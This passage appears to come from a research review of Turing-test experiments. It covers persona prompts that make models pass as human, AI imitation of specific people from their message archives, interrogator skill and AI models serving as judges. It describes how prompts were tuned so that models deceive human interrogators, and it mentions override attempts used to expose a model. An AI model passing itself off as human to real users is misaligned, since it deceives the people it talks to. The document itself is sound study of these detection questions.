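Before collecting data in Finland, Segersven and Henttonen predicted that judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance, partly because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal language of most published text. Finland also has one of the highest rates of AI use in Europe, so its people should be familiar with how chatbots write. In earlier imitation games without machines, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland,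 had difficulty passing as majority Finns.

Each of the 36 participants judged one pair of witnesses while also serving as the human witness for someone else. The judge asked both witnesses the same question, compared the answers and gave a provisional verdict. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes, far longer than in San Diego.

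To limit their own influence on the result, Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own persona prompt. The persona was a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes casually, forgets details and is sometimes evasive. The prompt placed the character in Finland but included no home city, news or clock, so this witness had the lowest level of access in the table.

The judges still did no better than chance over the 36 games. Their provisional verdicts were no better than their final ones. Of the 178 provisional verdicts, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided.

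Segersven and Henttonen also classified each provisional verdict by the evidence it was based on. The score in the table is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of verdicts, so a score of zero is no better than chance.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a personal self | 73 | 0.14 |
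| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Language misled the judges most. In 23 verdicts, judges explicitly took colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human, but only 2 of those verdicts were right. As Segersven and Henttonen had expected, the judges shared a way of speaking with the human witness, but they didn't realise that the model could imitate it.

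So a model can do well in a long test without any live information, at least against judges who seldom ask for it. Only 14 verdicts depended on whether the witness had access to the physical world, and these were no more accurate than chance, though 14 is too few to conclude much. No judge met a version of ChatGPT 5.2 that had news or a clock, so the study doesn't show whether either would have helped it.

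A national culture is also fairly easy common ground for a model, since millions of people have written about it. A narrower group may be harder to imitate. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model had mastered the sport's slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Search probably wouldn't have fixed that, because the model already knew the facts.

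### Imitating a particular person

Friends share more specific common ground than climbers or Finns do. *Who are you?* introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which two players both claim to be the same acquaintance of the interrogator, who chats with them and must pick the real one. When the interrogator and both players were people who knew each other well, interrogators picked correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing.

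The researchers then built an AI to imitate the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it access to an archive of 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024. He had written about 39% of the messages. He also took a 120-question personality test, described his own writing style, and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software retrieved the 50 passages of the archive that most resembled the current chat. The prompt was about 31,000 tokens long, including about 25,000 tokens of old messages.

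Twenty of the author's friends took part without knowing that any player might be an AI. In ten rounds, the AI competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and interrogators chose the AI in seven. In twenty other rounds, the AI competed against the author himself, and interrogators correctly chose him in thirteen. Neither result differs reliably from chance (p = 0.34 and 0.26), so it is unclear whether the AI was better than a friend or worse than the author. The author was typing in two chats at once when he played against the AI, which may have made him seem less like himself.

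When the researchers asked at the end whether any player could have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. None of them mentioned the timing of the replies. The AI took about 25 seconds per reply, close to the median of 26 seconds for people, although people's times varied much more.

The AI seldom invented facts, but it made surprisingly little use of the relevant ones it knew about the author's life. One friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't respond to it. In another game, it mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and the interrogator began to wonder whether the author had ever been to New York.

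The rules may partly explain this. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and couldn't ask unrelated personal questions. Friends therefore had few chances to test the AI's memory and mostly noticed its style, which they often found exaggerated. One complained about "the overuse of emojis".

The study closest to the missing ablation also used personal records. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) used AI to imitate 12 people and asked 114 of their acquaintances to chat for three minutes with either the real person or an AI. The most convincing AI was a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, further trained on each person's own messages. They tested it with no memory, with simple retrieval, and with a more elaborate system that summarised years of messages into themes and looked up details under the relevant theme.

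| Version of the trained model | Pass rate | Rating on personal topics | Rating on general topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42% | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Simple retrieval | 41% | 3.94 | 2.97 |
| Organised memory | 44% | 4.17 | 3.19 |

The ratings run from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The real people passed in 71% of their chats.

Memory made almost no difference to the pass rate, but the 95% interval for the gain from organised memory runs from about −11 to 15 points, so a useful improvement is still possible. The model may also have learned some personal facts from the messages during training, in which case even the version without memory had some of that information.

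The ratings suggest that organised memory may have made the model seem more human when the topic was personal, such as a favourite holiday, and slightly less human when it was general, such as pineapple on pizza. Neither change is reliable on its own, and the difference between them is borderline (p is about 0.06). Memories that the conversation didn't call for may have made the model seem less human.

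Information also couldn't make up for the wrong style. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same organised memory and a sample of the person's chats, but didn't train them on the messages. GPT-4o passed in only 5% of its chats and Claude in 25%. Both were too enthusiastic, and GPT-4o was also too polished.

### A design for the missing ablation

A good ablation would use the same model and persona at every level of access to live information and other tools. The persona should already be convincing, because interrogators will reject a witness with an obviously artificial style no matter what it knows. For this reason, Shi and colleagues tested memory mainly on their best model.

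A three-party test with strangers could cover the first four levels. Each level should include everything in the one before it:

1. the rules and the persona only
2. a list of recent news
3. a clock and a home city
4. web search during the chat

Comparing neighbouring levels then shows what each addition contributes. The software should assign the levels at random and use the same distribution of reply delays for all of them. The delays should allow enough time for a search, so that the witness with search isn't also the slowest. At the first level, news from before the end of the model's training could fill the space in the prompt, so that the levels don't differ in prompt length as well as information.

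If interrogators can ask whatever they like, few will ask for current facts. In the three-party study, 13% of games included questions about the witness's situation, such as the weather, and 12% included questions about knowledge and reasoning, such as current events. Both categories also cover other questions, so at most about a quarter of games needed live information, and probably far fewer.

The effect of live information on the overall win rate is roughly the share of games in which the interrogator asks for current facts, multiplied by the effect in those games. Suppose lacking current facts lowers the win rate from 50% to 20% in those games. If one game in ten includes such a question, the overall rate falls by only three points, to 47%, and an experiment would need more than 4,000 games at each level of live information to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If every game included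 such a question, about 40 games at each level would be enough. The true effect in those games is probably smaller than 30 points, and detecting a 10-point drop would take about 390 games at each level, even with such a question in every game.

The experimenter should therefore fix the share of questions about recent events. In a game of six questions, for example, the interrogator could choose four freely and take two from a list written that morning. One of the two should have an answer that most people know, such as the result of a big match the night before, and the other should be about something recent that few people know. Both witnesses would receive both questions, and the human witness would be allowed to look things up.

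Live information should help the model pass when a question is about a well-known fact, but search may hurt its chances when the fact is obscure and it answers too readily. To separate these effects, the software could assign two well-known facts to some games and two obscure ones to others. The experimenter should also check that the witness's answers become more accurate with more access. If they don't, the model isn't using the information, and its win rate doesn't measure the information's effect.

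Fixing the questions makes the games less natural, so the win rates wouldn't predict how often the model passes in an ordinary chat. But the experimenter could estimate that rate by weighting the results according to how often people ask for current facts when they choose their own questions.

Personal records need a separate experiment, because the interrogators must know the person the model imitates. The same trained model would take the test with and without access to the records, and the interrogators would ask about shared experiences instead of the news. Some questions should concern small events from years ago that a real friend has probably forgotten, to find out whether the model's answers show more detail than a person would remember.

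## Varying the human interrogator: knowledge, practice and questioning

An experimenter can randomly assign the model, the prompt and live information because they are all part of the witness, but interrogators come with their own level of skill. Most of the evidence about skill comes from comparing people who already differed, often in several ways at once, so it is weaker than the evidence about personas.

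An interrogator's skill can mean knowing how language models work, having practice at spotting them, sharing a background with the human witness, or choosing good questions. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a programmer who understands how a model generates each word may still choose poor questions and spend five minutes asking about hobbies.

### Knowledge of language models

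After their first game in the 2023 public study, players could fill in a survey about themselves. Jones and Bergen compared the answers with the players' accuracy and found that only knowledge of language models had a reliable effect (z = 2.59, p = 0.012, where z is the effect divided by its standard error). The difference was mostly between players who said they knew nothing about the models and the rest.

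Before the 2024 trial, Jones and Bergen predicted that knowledge would again help interrogators. Interrogators rated their familiarity with language models on a four-point scale, and the ratings had no relation to their accuracy (p = 0.869). Knowledge also had no consistent effect in the five-minute three-party games and no significant effect in the 15-minute ones.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The public study had almost 12 times as many games as the trial, and z grows with the square root of the number of games. If knowledge had helped just as much in the trial, the expected z would have been only

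2.59 × √(402 / 4,730) ≈ 0.75.

The trial would then have had about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant effect, and the five-minute three-party study a little over a one-in-five chance. The calculation is rough, partly because some players in the public game skipped the survey. But most interrogators in the trial had some knowledge of language models, so the trial included few of the people who had done worst in the public game.

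The positive result is also open to doubt. Machines were the witnesses in 83% of the public games, so a player could score well just by usually answering "AI". People who have heard of language models may be more likely to give that answer without being better at telling machines from people.

Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the analysis with d′, which is meant to separate discrimination from suspicion. They describe the results as similar in the main text, but in the appendix no trait had a significant effect (all p > 0.1). The d′ analysis doesn't settle the matter either, because almost half the players had only one game. Suppose a player meets one machine and catches it. With the correction for small numbers, the share of machines caught becomes 1.5 out of 2, or 0.75. The player has met no humans, so the share of humans wrongly called machines becomes 0.5 out of 1, or 0.5. The player's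 d′ is then z(0.75) − z(0.5) = 0.67, and it would have been −0.67 if the machine had passed. For such a player, d′ contains the same information as accuracy, and suspicion can inflate it just as easily.

### Chatbot use, age and other traits

Frequent use of chatbots might teach people how machines write, even if they don't know how the models work, but it didn't predict accuracy in any of the San Diego experiments. Zhao and colleagues had over 3,800 people compare written answers to questions about short stories, and found no relation between chatbot use and d′ in three of their four conditions. In the fourth, where participants had to pick out GPT-5's answer from a pair, frequent users did better and relied more on the features that actually distinguished the two sources. One positive result in four could be chance, but it is plausible, because experience with chatbots should help most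 with recognising a chatbot.

The wording of the task also mattered. Zhao and colleagues found that people did better when asked which of two answers came from GPT-5 (d′ = 0.77) than when asked which came from a human (d′ = 0.27), although identifying one answer also identifies the other. In three-party tests, interrogators normally have to identify the human, which may be the harder question.

Older interrogators were less accurate in the 2024 trial (p = 0.025). Jones and Bergen suggested that younger people's exposure to new technology may make them harder to fool. But they examined several traits, and age had no consistent effect in the later studies.

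The five-minute three-party study illustrates the risk of examining many traits. It tested about nine in each of two groups, so roughly one significant result would be likely by chance. It found four, none of which appeared in both groups. Among Prolific workers, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games completed and how intelligent they thought AI was. Among students, it varied only with how accurate they thought they had been.

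General reasoning ability may be a better predictor. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted how well people recognised AI-generated text, while empathy and time spent on social media did not. The participants read finished text, so it is unclear whether the same ability would help someone thinking of questions during a chat.

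### Practice in the public game

The evidence is stronger for practice than for knowledge. Players in the public game became more accurate as they played more (z = 7.43, p < 0.001). The website showed them who the witness was after each round, so they could learn from their mistakes.

Interrogators may have learned to tell people from machines as they played. But good players may also have enjoyed the game more and stayed longer, in which case the later games would have better interrogators even if nobody improved. The evidence about long practice comes from few players, since 88% played fewer than four games. Jones and Bergen used a statistical model that let the effect of practice differ between interrogators, which partly accounts for individual differences. Comparing each person's early games with their later ones would test more directly whether people improved.

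Players may also have learned that most of their partners were machines. Someone who always answered "AI" would have been right in 83% of the analyzed games. Jones and Bergen reduced this problem by removing games that followed three machines in a row, but players could still notice how rarely they met a person.

Growing suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose with human witnesses too (z = 2.52, p = 0.012). If players had only become readier to answer "AI", they would have misjudged more of the real people. The z value was higher with machine witnesses (z = 7.15) mostly because there were five times as many of those games. Multiplying 2.52 by √5 to adjust for this gives 5.6. Suspicion may still have added a little to a real improvement.

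Another rough check is to subtract the first games from the published totals for all games, which gives the accuracy in later games. The number of games is in brackets.

| Witness | Accuracy in first games | Accuracy in later games |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 63% (308) | 68% (485) |
| GPT-4, Dragon prompt | 49% (709) | 57% (146) |
| GPT-4, November prompt | 57% (87) | 72% (359) |
| ELIZA | 85% (39) | 76% (132) |

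For November, d′ rose from about 0.5 to just over 1, while the overall leaning towards either verdict changed little. That fits better with improved discrimination than with suspicion alone, although the later games came from people who had chosen to continue. ELIZA is the only machine in the table that did better in later games. This could be chance, or experienced players may have expected a modern chatbot and found ELIZA too crude to be one.

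Some of the learning may have been specific to particular characters. November, a sardonic character, appeared in 446 games, and Jones and Bergen included "recognizes persona" among their categories of interrogators' reasons. A player who had met the same character twice could identify it the third time without getting better at spotting a new one.

The three-party study removed two of these complications. Everyone knew that exactly one witness was human, and the number of rounds was fixed, so good players couldn't stay longer. Participants got no feedback between rounds. The number of games completed was related to accuracy among Prolific workers but not among students. This result doesn't contradict the improvement in the public game, because four rounds without feedback are a weak test of practice.

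### Students and Prolific workers

In the five-minute three-party games, students picked the real human more often than Prolific workers did against every machine. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose correctly.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 31% | 24% | 6 |
| LLaMa, persona | 55% | 35% | 19 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 72% | 58% | 14 |
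| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 74% | 53% | 21 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 83% | 75% | 9 |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | 9 |

Over all games, students were right 61% of the time and Prolific workers 47%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Taken individually, only the two differences for LLaMa are statistically significant. Whether LLaMa with the persona won more than half its games depended on which group it faced, whereas GPT-4.5 with the persona won easily against both.

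The students may have been right more often because they were better interrogators or because the human witnesses in their games were more convincing. In these three-party tests, the witnesses competing against the machines were students in the student games and Prolific workers in the others. The students' average age was 21 and the Prolific workers' was 39, so a student may have seemed more human next to a machine that was imitating a 19-year-old.

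The prompts also differed slightly, and the facts they gave about one group may have helped the models more than the facts about the other.

Common ground is another possible explanation for the students' higher accuracy, because students can ask each other about campus life. If this were the main reason, their lead should have appeared mostly in games with questions about shared experience. However, Jones and Bergen found that students were more accurate with all but one of the questioning strategies examined. Prolific workers asked more often about emotions and taboo subjects, and students asked more logic and maths questions, but this difference doesn't explain why students did better with nearly every strategy. More attentive interrogators or more convincing human witnesses would explain it better.

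To separate the effects of interrogators and witnesses, researchers could have students and Prolific workers question the same mixture of witnesses. If both groups were equally accurate when the human witness was a student, the students' lead in accuracy would be due to the witnesses rather than the interrogators.

### Which questions accompany correct verdicts

Interrogators made a lot of small talk in all these experiments. The table lists the most common kinds of question in each San Diego study, the share of games or interrogators that used them, and the strategies that accompanied the most and least accurate verdicts.

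| Study | Most common | Most accurate | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public game, 2023 | Small talk (27%), knowledge and reasoning (23%) | Languages other than English, humour, human experiences | Opinions, daily activities, weather |
| Randomised trial, 2024 | Small talk (36%), social and emotional questions (25%) | Accusations, logic and maths, human experiences | Not reported |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | Small talk (61%), social and emotional questions (50%) | Strange messages, attempts to override the model's instructions | Weather, human experiences |

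Questions about human experiences were among the most effective in the first two studies and among the least effective in the third. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a lot of text about experiences such as being in love, which may make these experiences easy to imitate. But GPT-4 was also trained on such text, so this doesn't explain why the result changed. The later models may have been better at imitating human experiences, or the earlier results may have reflected who asked these questions rather than how well the questions worked.

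Accusing the witness of being an AI is an example of why such correlations can mislead. In the 2024 trial, interrogators who did this were right 80% of the time, compared with an average of about 60% for all interrogators. As Jones and Bergen suggest, an interrogator probably makes the accusation after noticing something suspicious, so the accusation results from spotting the machine rather than helping to spot it.

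A simpler reason to distrust the figure is that three-quarters of the interrogators had a machine as their witness. If they had made accusations at random and stuck to them, they would have been right about 75% of the time. The remaining five percentage points are a small difference, and part of it may come from interrogators who faced ELIZA, whose odd replies may have prompted accusations and made it easy to identify as a machine.

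The other strategies have the same problem. Interrogators were 78% accurate when they asked logic and maths questions and 75% accurate when they asked about human experiences, but people who ask such questions may be more suspicious or more skilful in general. An interrogator's questions also depend on what the witness has already said. A witness who gives dull, evasive answers may provoke stranger questions than one who chats happily about football.

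In the three-party test, interrogators can't improve their accuracy by answering "AI" more often, so the success of strange messages and attempted overrides is somewhat stronger evidence that these tactics work. They could work by taking the model outside the kinds of conversation it learned from. However, interrogators used them infrequently, and Jones and Bergen say that those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

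A proper test would assign strategies to interrogators at random, for example by telling one group to ask logic questions and another to make small talk, with both groups facing the same witnesses. Jones and Bergen proposed this kind of experiment in 2024, and in 2026 they still listed teaching such techniques as future work. Even a successful technique might stop working, because whoever writes the next prompt could prepare the model for it.

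### Training people with feedback

Experiments with written text provide better evidence that people can learn. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Each participant saw 17 pairs, plus three attention checks, and said which passage was human and how confident they were. Some participants, chosen at random, were told after every pair whether they were right, while the others got their results only at the end.

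The group with immediate feedback became significantly more accurate. This result rules out the main rival explanations for the improvement in the public game. Participants who were doing well couldn't choose to stay longer, and every pair contained one human text and one machine text, so learning that machines were common couldn't improve accuracy.

Feedback also improved people's judgement of their own ability. Without it, participants made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Participants started with wrong ideas about AI writing, including how rigid and how readable it would be. An interrogator with the same misconceptions could play many games without feedback and only become more certain of them. In the public Turing test, confident verdicts were more often right when the witness was a machine, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy when the witness was human.

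Instruction before the task can also help. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared written advice about useful cues, labelled examples with explanations, and pairs of labelled texts. All three improved performance, but only the improvement from labelled examples with explanations was statistically significant.

Training can make people better at detecting AI without making them more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 30 minutes of training raised analysts' accuracy at spotting AI-generated images by 9 percentage points, from 72%. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, so they weren't just calling more images fake. The visual flaws they learned about would be useless in a text chat, but the training reduced an error that interrogators also make when they judge real people to be machines.

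The closest evidence from live chat comes from *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a game in which teams of three to five middle-school students joined an anonymous group chat with an equal number of bots. Each bot used GPT-4o-mini to impersonate one student and copied that student's writing style during the game. After each 100-second round, the students voted on whom to remove, and at the end they learned who had been human.

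Students at a summer camp played on two days and were more accurate on the second, even though the researchers had collected more personal information to make the bots more convincing. The students also relied less on language and more on shared experiences and the social situation.

This suggests that practice can help in a live conversation, but no comparison group played for the first time on the second day. The students may have got to know each other better at camp, which would have made impostors easier to spot even without practice at detecting AI. Unlike someone alone with a stranger online, they could also talk as a group and knew that half the participants were bots.

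### Frequent users as experts

Some people are extremely good at recognising AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked five people to judge 60 nonfiction articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the five rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were hardly better than chance. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, labelled almost every article correctly.

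The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Together, the five experts correctly identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI, giving a combined d′ of more than 3, compared with about 0.1 for the others. They had received no training or feedback from the researchers. Over five experiments, the experts' majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles.

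This is a very large difference, but the sample is small, and the researchers selected most of the experts to resemble someone who had already succeeded. People who edit text for a living may also be unusually careful readers, whether or not they use AI. Still, the new recruits' success makes it unlikely that the first expert was merely lucky.

It also helps to explain why chatbot use predicted nothing in San Diego. Some of the people who did badly with the articles used language models for tasks other than writing. If the useful experience is correcting AI prose every day, a survey that covers only how often people use chatbots won't measure it.

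The experts' skill might not transfer well to a live Turing test, because an article of several hundred words gives the reader far more evidence than a few short messages. The most common clues were words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and formulaic sentences and conclusions. A model playing a bored teenager who replies in under five words would have little room for any of these.

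There are also reasons for optimism. Russell and colleagues tried to hide the signs of AI by paraphrasing articles and by instructing OpenAI's o1-Pro to write more like a human. The majority vote was still right about every article in both experiments. A good interrogator can also ask follow-up questions, unlike someone reading an article.

A rule that helps detect one model's writing can fail on another's. One expert caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's, and none of those that o1-Pro wrote under instructions to sound human. This expert's mistake was to trust informality too much as a sign of a human author. Judges in the Finnish test made a similar mistake with colloquial language. Another expert, who focused on typical AI vocabulary, did worse with articles by Anthropic's Claude, which overuses different words.

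Expertise in the subject of a text is different from expertise in AI. Milička and colleagues describe a study of teachers judging students' English essays. Experienced teachers were slightly better than beginners at identifying the source of good essays but couldn't identify the source of poor ones, apparently because they didn't expect AI to write badly. A persona prompt that makes a capable model act ignorant and careless relies on the same assumption.

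### Paying interrogators and choosing the best

Interrogators' low accuracy might reflect a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether incentives lead people to tell humans from AI more accurately.

Rahimov and colleagues offered a bonus in their paired chats, but they changed the format at the same time, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed to the result. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy didn't improve people's overall performance at a rating task, although it may have helped on difficult items. That task didn't involve spotting machines, so it is weak evidence about interrogators. A bonus should help interrogators who aren't trying, but it won't help those who are carefully looking for the wrong signs.

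The Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner established in 1990, used a panel of expert judges, who awarded smaller prizes each year but never the grand prize. This record is weak evidence of how experts would do against current models, because most of the contest's history predates them. It also doesn't show how much expertise helped, since ordinary people can usually identify simple chatbots too. Turing's forecast was about "an average interrogator", so a panel of experts is a harder test than he had in mind.

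A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes choosing judges by performance instead of reputation. One phase would identify the people who are best at telling humans from machines, and the next would test chatbots against them. The phases need to be separate because a judge can do well in a few games by luck. If all 284 participants in the five-minute three-party study had guessed at random in four games each, about 18 of them would have had a perfect score. In new games, those lucky judges would be right about 50% of the time, while skilled judges should continue to do better.

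## Using AI models as interrogators

Experiments with human interrogators are slow and expensive, and it would be much easier to have a language model give the verdicts. According to the prompt from the three-party study, which *Inverse Turing Bench* reprints, Prolific workers get $13.75 for about 50 minutes. Each worker was due to interrogate in four games, so a game cost about $3.40 before Prolific's fees. Testing four models with four prompts and three levels of live information would involve 48 combinations, and playing 100 games of each would take 1,200 workers and cost $16,500 before fees.

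A model can serve as a live interrogator, which chooses its own questions and reacts to the answers, or as a judge, which only reads a finished transcript. A judge saves less work, because someone still has to question the witness every time the experimenter changes the prompt.

In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test, in which a machine acts as the judge. Rathi, Bergen and Jones explain in *Judging the Judges* (2025) that the machine would pass by making the same judgements as people, including the same mistakes. An AI model standing in for human interrogators should meet the same standard, because a judge that catches every machine wouldn't show how often people would be fooled.

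### Reading one transcript at a time

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Ishika Rathi and three colleagues, including Jones and Bergen, showed transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a new group of people. They called the version with human readers a displaced test. The models and the human readers were both less accurate than the original interrogators, and both judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they judged the real people to be. The human readers were right 49% of the time, compared with 65% for the interrogators. But these two groups came from different populations, so the gap might have had nothing to do with reading transcripts instead of asking questions.

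*Judging the Judges* repeated the experiment with one population. In the live part, 111 undergraduates played 616 two-party games, 395 of them with machines. Most of the machines were GPT-4o with one of nine prompts, and ELIZA served as the weak opponent. Another 50 people each read 50 transcripts, and GPT-4o judged the same transcripts. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

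| Judge | Accuracy | Real people judged human | Machines judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 64% | 71% | 40% | 0.81 |
| People reading transcripts | 60% | 73% | 47% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 49% | 92% | 75% | 0.73 |

The human readers did about as well as the interrogators this time, so asking the questions yourself may matter less than the 2024 result suggested. Or the interrogators may not have asked very useful questions.

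GPT-4o was clearly the least accurate, and this seems to be mostly because it leaned towards answering "human". It judged 81% of all witnesses to be human, when 64% of them were machines. Its d′ value suggests that it separated people from machines about as well as the human readers did, which doesn't support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that it is less sensitive than people to the difference. The d′ values are rough, because they pool witnesses as different as ELIZA and GPT-4o with a good persona, and the margin of error for GPT-4o is about 0.3.

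GPT-4o made different mistakes from people. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 among the human readers and 0.43 between the readers and the interrogators, but only 0.20 between GPT-4o and the interrogators. GPT-4o was much more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of an AI, and informality or humour as signs of a human. A persona prompt that asks for slang and typos is well suited to fooling such a judge. GPT-4o judged the witness with the best persona to be human 95% of the time, more often than it judged real people to be human.

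### Choosing between two transcripts

*Inverse Turing Bench* gives the judge a pair of transcripts and asks which witness is human, so a tendency to answer "human" can't affect the score. The judge has to ignore what the interrogator wrote. The 557 pairs come from the five-minute three-party games. The table compares the two best language models with the people who held the conversations.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
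|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Both models were far more accurate than the interrogators, so they are better detectors but poor substitutes for human interrogators. The machines with a persona won 60% of these games against people. They would have won 41% if Opus had given the verdicts, and the experimenter would have concluded that they usually lose.

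The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable a text's words are to a language model. Given only the witnesses' messages, it picked the human in 89% of pairs, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. An experimenter who used GPTZero to compare prompts would therefore miss the effect of the persona, which makes the biggest difference to human judges. GPTZero identified ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while Opus and GPT-5.5 did so every time. ELIZA's stock replies are obviously mechanical to a reader but lack the statistical patterns of a modern language model's text.

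High accuracy on this benchmark doesn't require much understanding of people. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, also reached 78% after training on labelled examples from the same set. Opus scored about the same with its reasoning on or off.

### Judging speech and self-descriptions

AI judges have done worse in some other settings. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 volunteers in short conversations with nine systems that listen and speak. They then played recordings to 397 people, who judged whether one of the speakers was human or a machine. Across 2,968 judgements, people accepted the systems as human 7% to 31% of the time. They accepted real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

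Nine off-the-shelf AI models couldn't reliably tell recordings of humans from recordings of machines, so Li and colleagues trained their own judge. It rates a conversation on 18 qualities, such as logical coherence and the use of fillers like "um", then combines the ratings in a linear formula, much as Hasan and colleagues did for text. Li and colleagues report that it works well, but they trained the final formula to identify which speakers were machines, which is a different task from predicting which machines would fool a listener.

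People also did better than models at identifying the source of short self-descriptions written in German. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that ten readers were right about 83% of the time and six chatbots about 67%. The readers relied partly on length and did worse when the researchers matched the texts' lengths.

### Models that ask their own questions

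*When machines judge humanness* (*Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, 2026), by four researchers from Université Paris Cité, reports the experiment most relevant to screening many prompts without human interrogators. Seven models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as interrogators. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven models, which played once with a minimal prompt and once with a detailed persona. There were 140 tests with human witnesses and 98 with machines, so each model apparently also questioned itself.

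Interrogators could ask up to ten questions and used about seven on average. They knew the answers might be false. According to El Balad, the persona was a slightly reserved 21-year-old who runs, plays jazz and makes the occasional spelling mistake. Inc. Russia reports that Claude at first refused to pose as a human but agreed after the researchers explained that it was for a study.

Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports that the interrogators correctly identified the machine in only 3 of 98 tests and the human in 123 of 140. The three machines they identified all had the minimal prompt. Overall, 126 of the 238 verdicts (53%) were correct. An interrogator that always answered "human" would have been right 59% of the time.

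The models were reluctant to accuse any witness of being a machine, and they also gave machines a higher average probability of being human (0.88) than they gave people (0.78).

The result adds little evidence that personas help. The interrogators caught no witness with the detailed persona, but they caught only three in 49 tests of the minimal prompt, which left the persona almost no room to do better. The difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.24).

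The interrogators most often asked about emotions (14%), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%). Claude asked more about reasoning and Gemini about abstract and creative subjects, while Qubit reports that Mistral's model asked surprisingly often about hobbies. These questions are quite unlike the strange messages and attempted overrides that accompanied correct verdicts in San Diego. Overly neat answers gave away the few witnesses that were caught.

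### How 3 in 98 and 78% can both hold

The difference in format partly explains why one model almost never spots a machine while another finds the human in 78% of pairs. If every Paris verdict was either "human" or "AI", the rates give a d′ of about −0.7 and an extremely strong leaning towards "human". With the same d′ but no such leaning, the interrogators would have caught about 36% of the machines instead of 3%. In a forced choice between a person and a machine, they would have picked the person about 31% of the time.

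The test format can make a large difference to accuracy, even for a judge with some ability. In *Judging the Judges*, GPT-4o judged 49% of single transcripts correctly, but its d′ of 0.73 predicts about 70% accuracy in a forced choice with similar witnesses.

That still leaves a gap between 31% and 78%, and newer judges probably account for some of it. On the same pairs in *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPT-3.5 scored 40%, GPT-4 48% and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, about 60%. The models used as interrogators in Paris came out a few months before Opus 4.1. Opus 4.6 also had an advantage that may not last, because it came out about a year after the witnesses it was judging. *Inverse Turing Bench* acknowledges that Opus 4.6's training data may have included text by those witnesses. The San Diego transcripts are public, so the training data could also have included some of the conversations themselves.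 How well Opus 4.6 would recognise a witness of its own generation is unknown.

The witnesses also differed. About half of the machines in *Inverse Turing Bench* had no persona, and some were ELIZA. With the persona, Opus scored 59%, much closer to chance.

Finally, Opus was reading conversations led by people who were trying to catch a machine, whereas the Paris models had to come up with their own questions. Recognising a suspicious answer is probably easier than thinking of a question that will produce one. Longer answers didn't make up for this difference in Paris, where the machines with the detailed persona averaged 39 words per answer and the volunteers 38. The San Diego persona called for replies of under five words.

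No published experiment seems to have separated these explanations. A simple first test would be to give Opus 4.6 the Paris transcripts. If it identified most of the machines, the older interrogators had failed to use evidence in the transcripts. If it identified hardly any, the interrogators' questions were probably too weak or the witnesses too convincing.

### What model verdicts are good for

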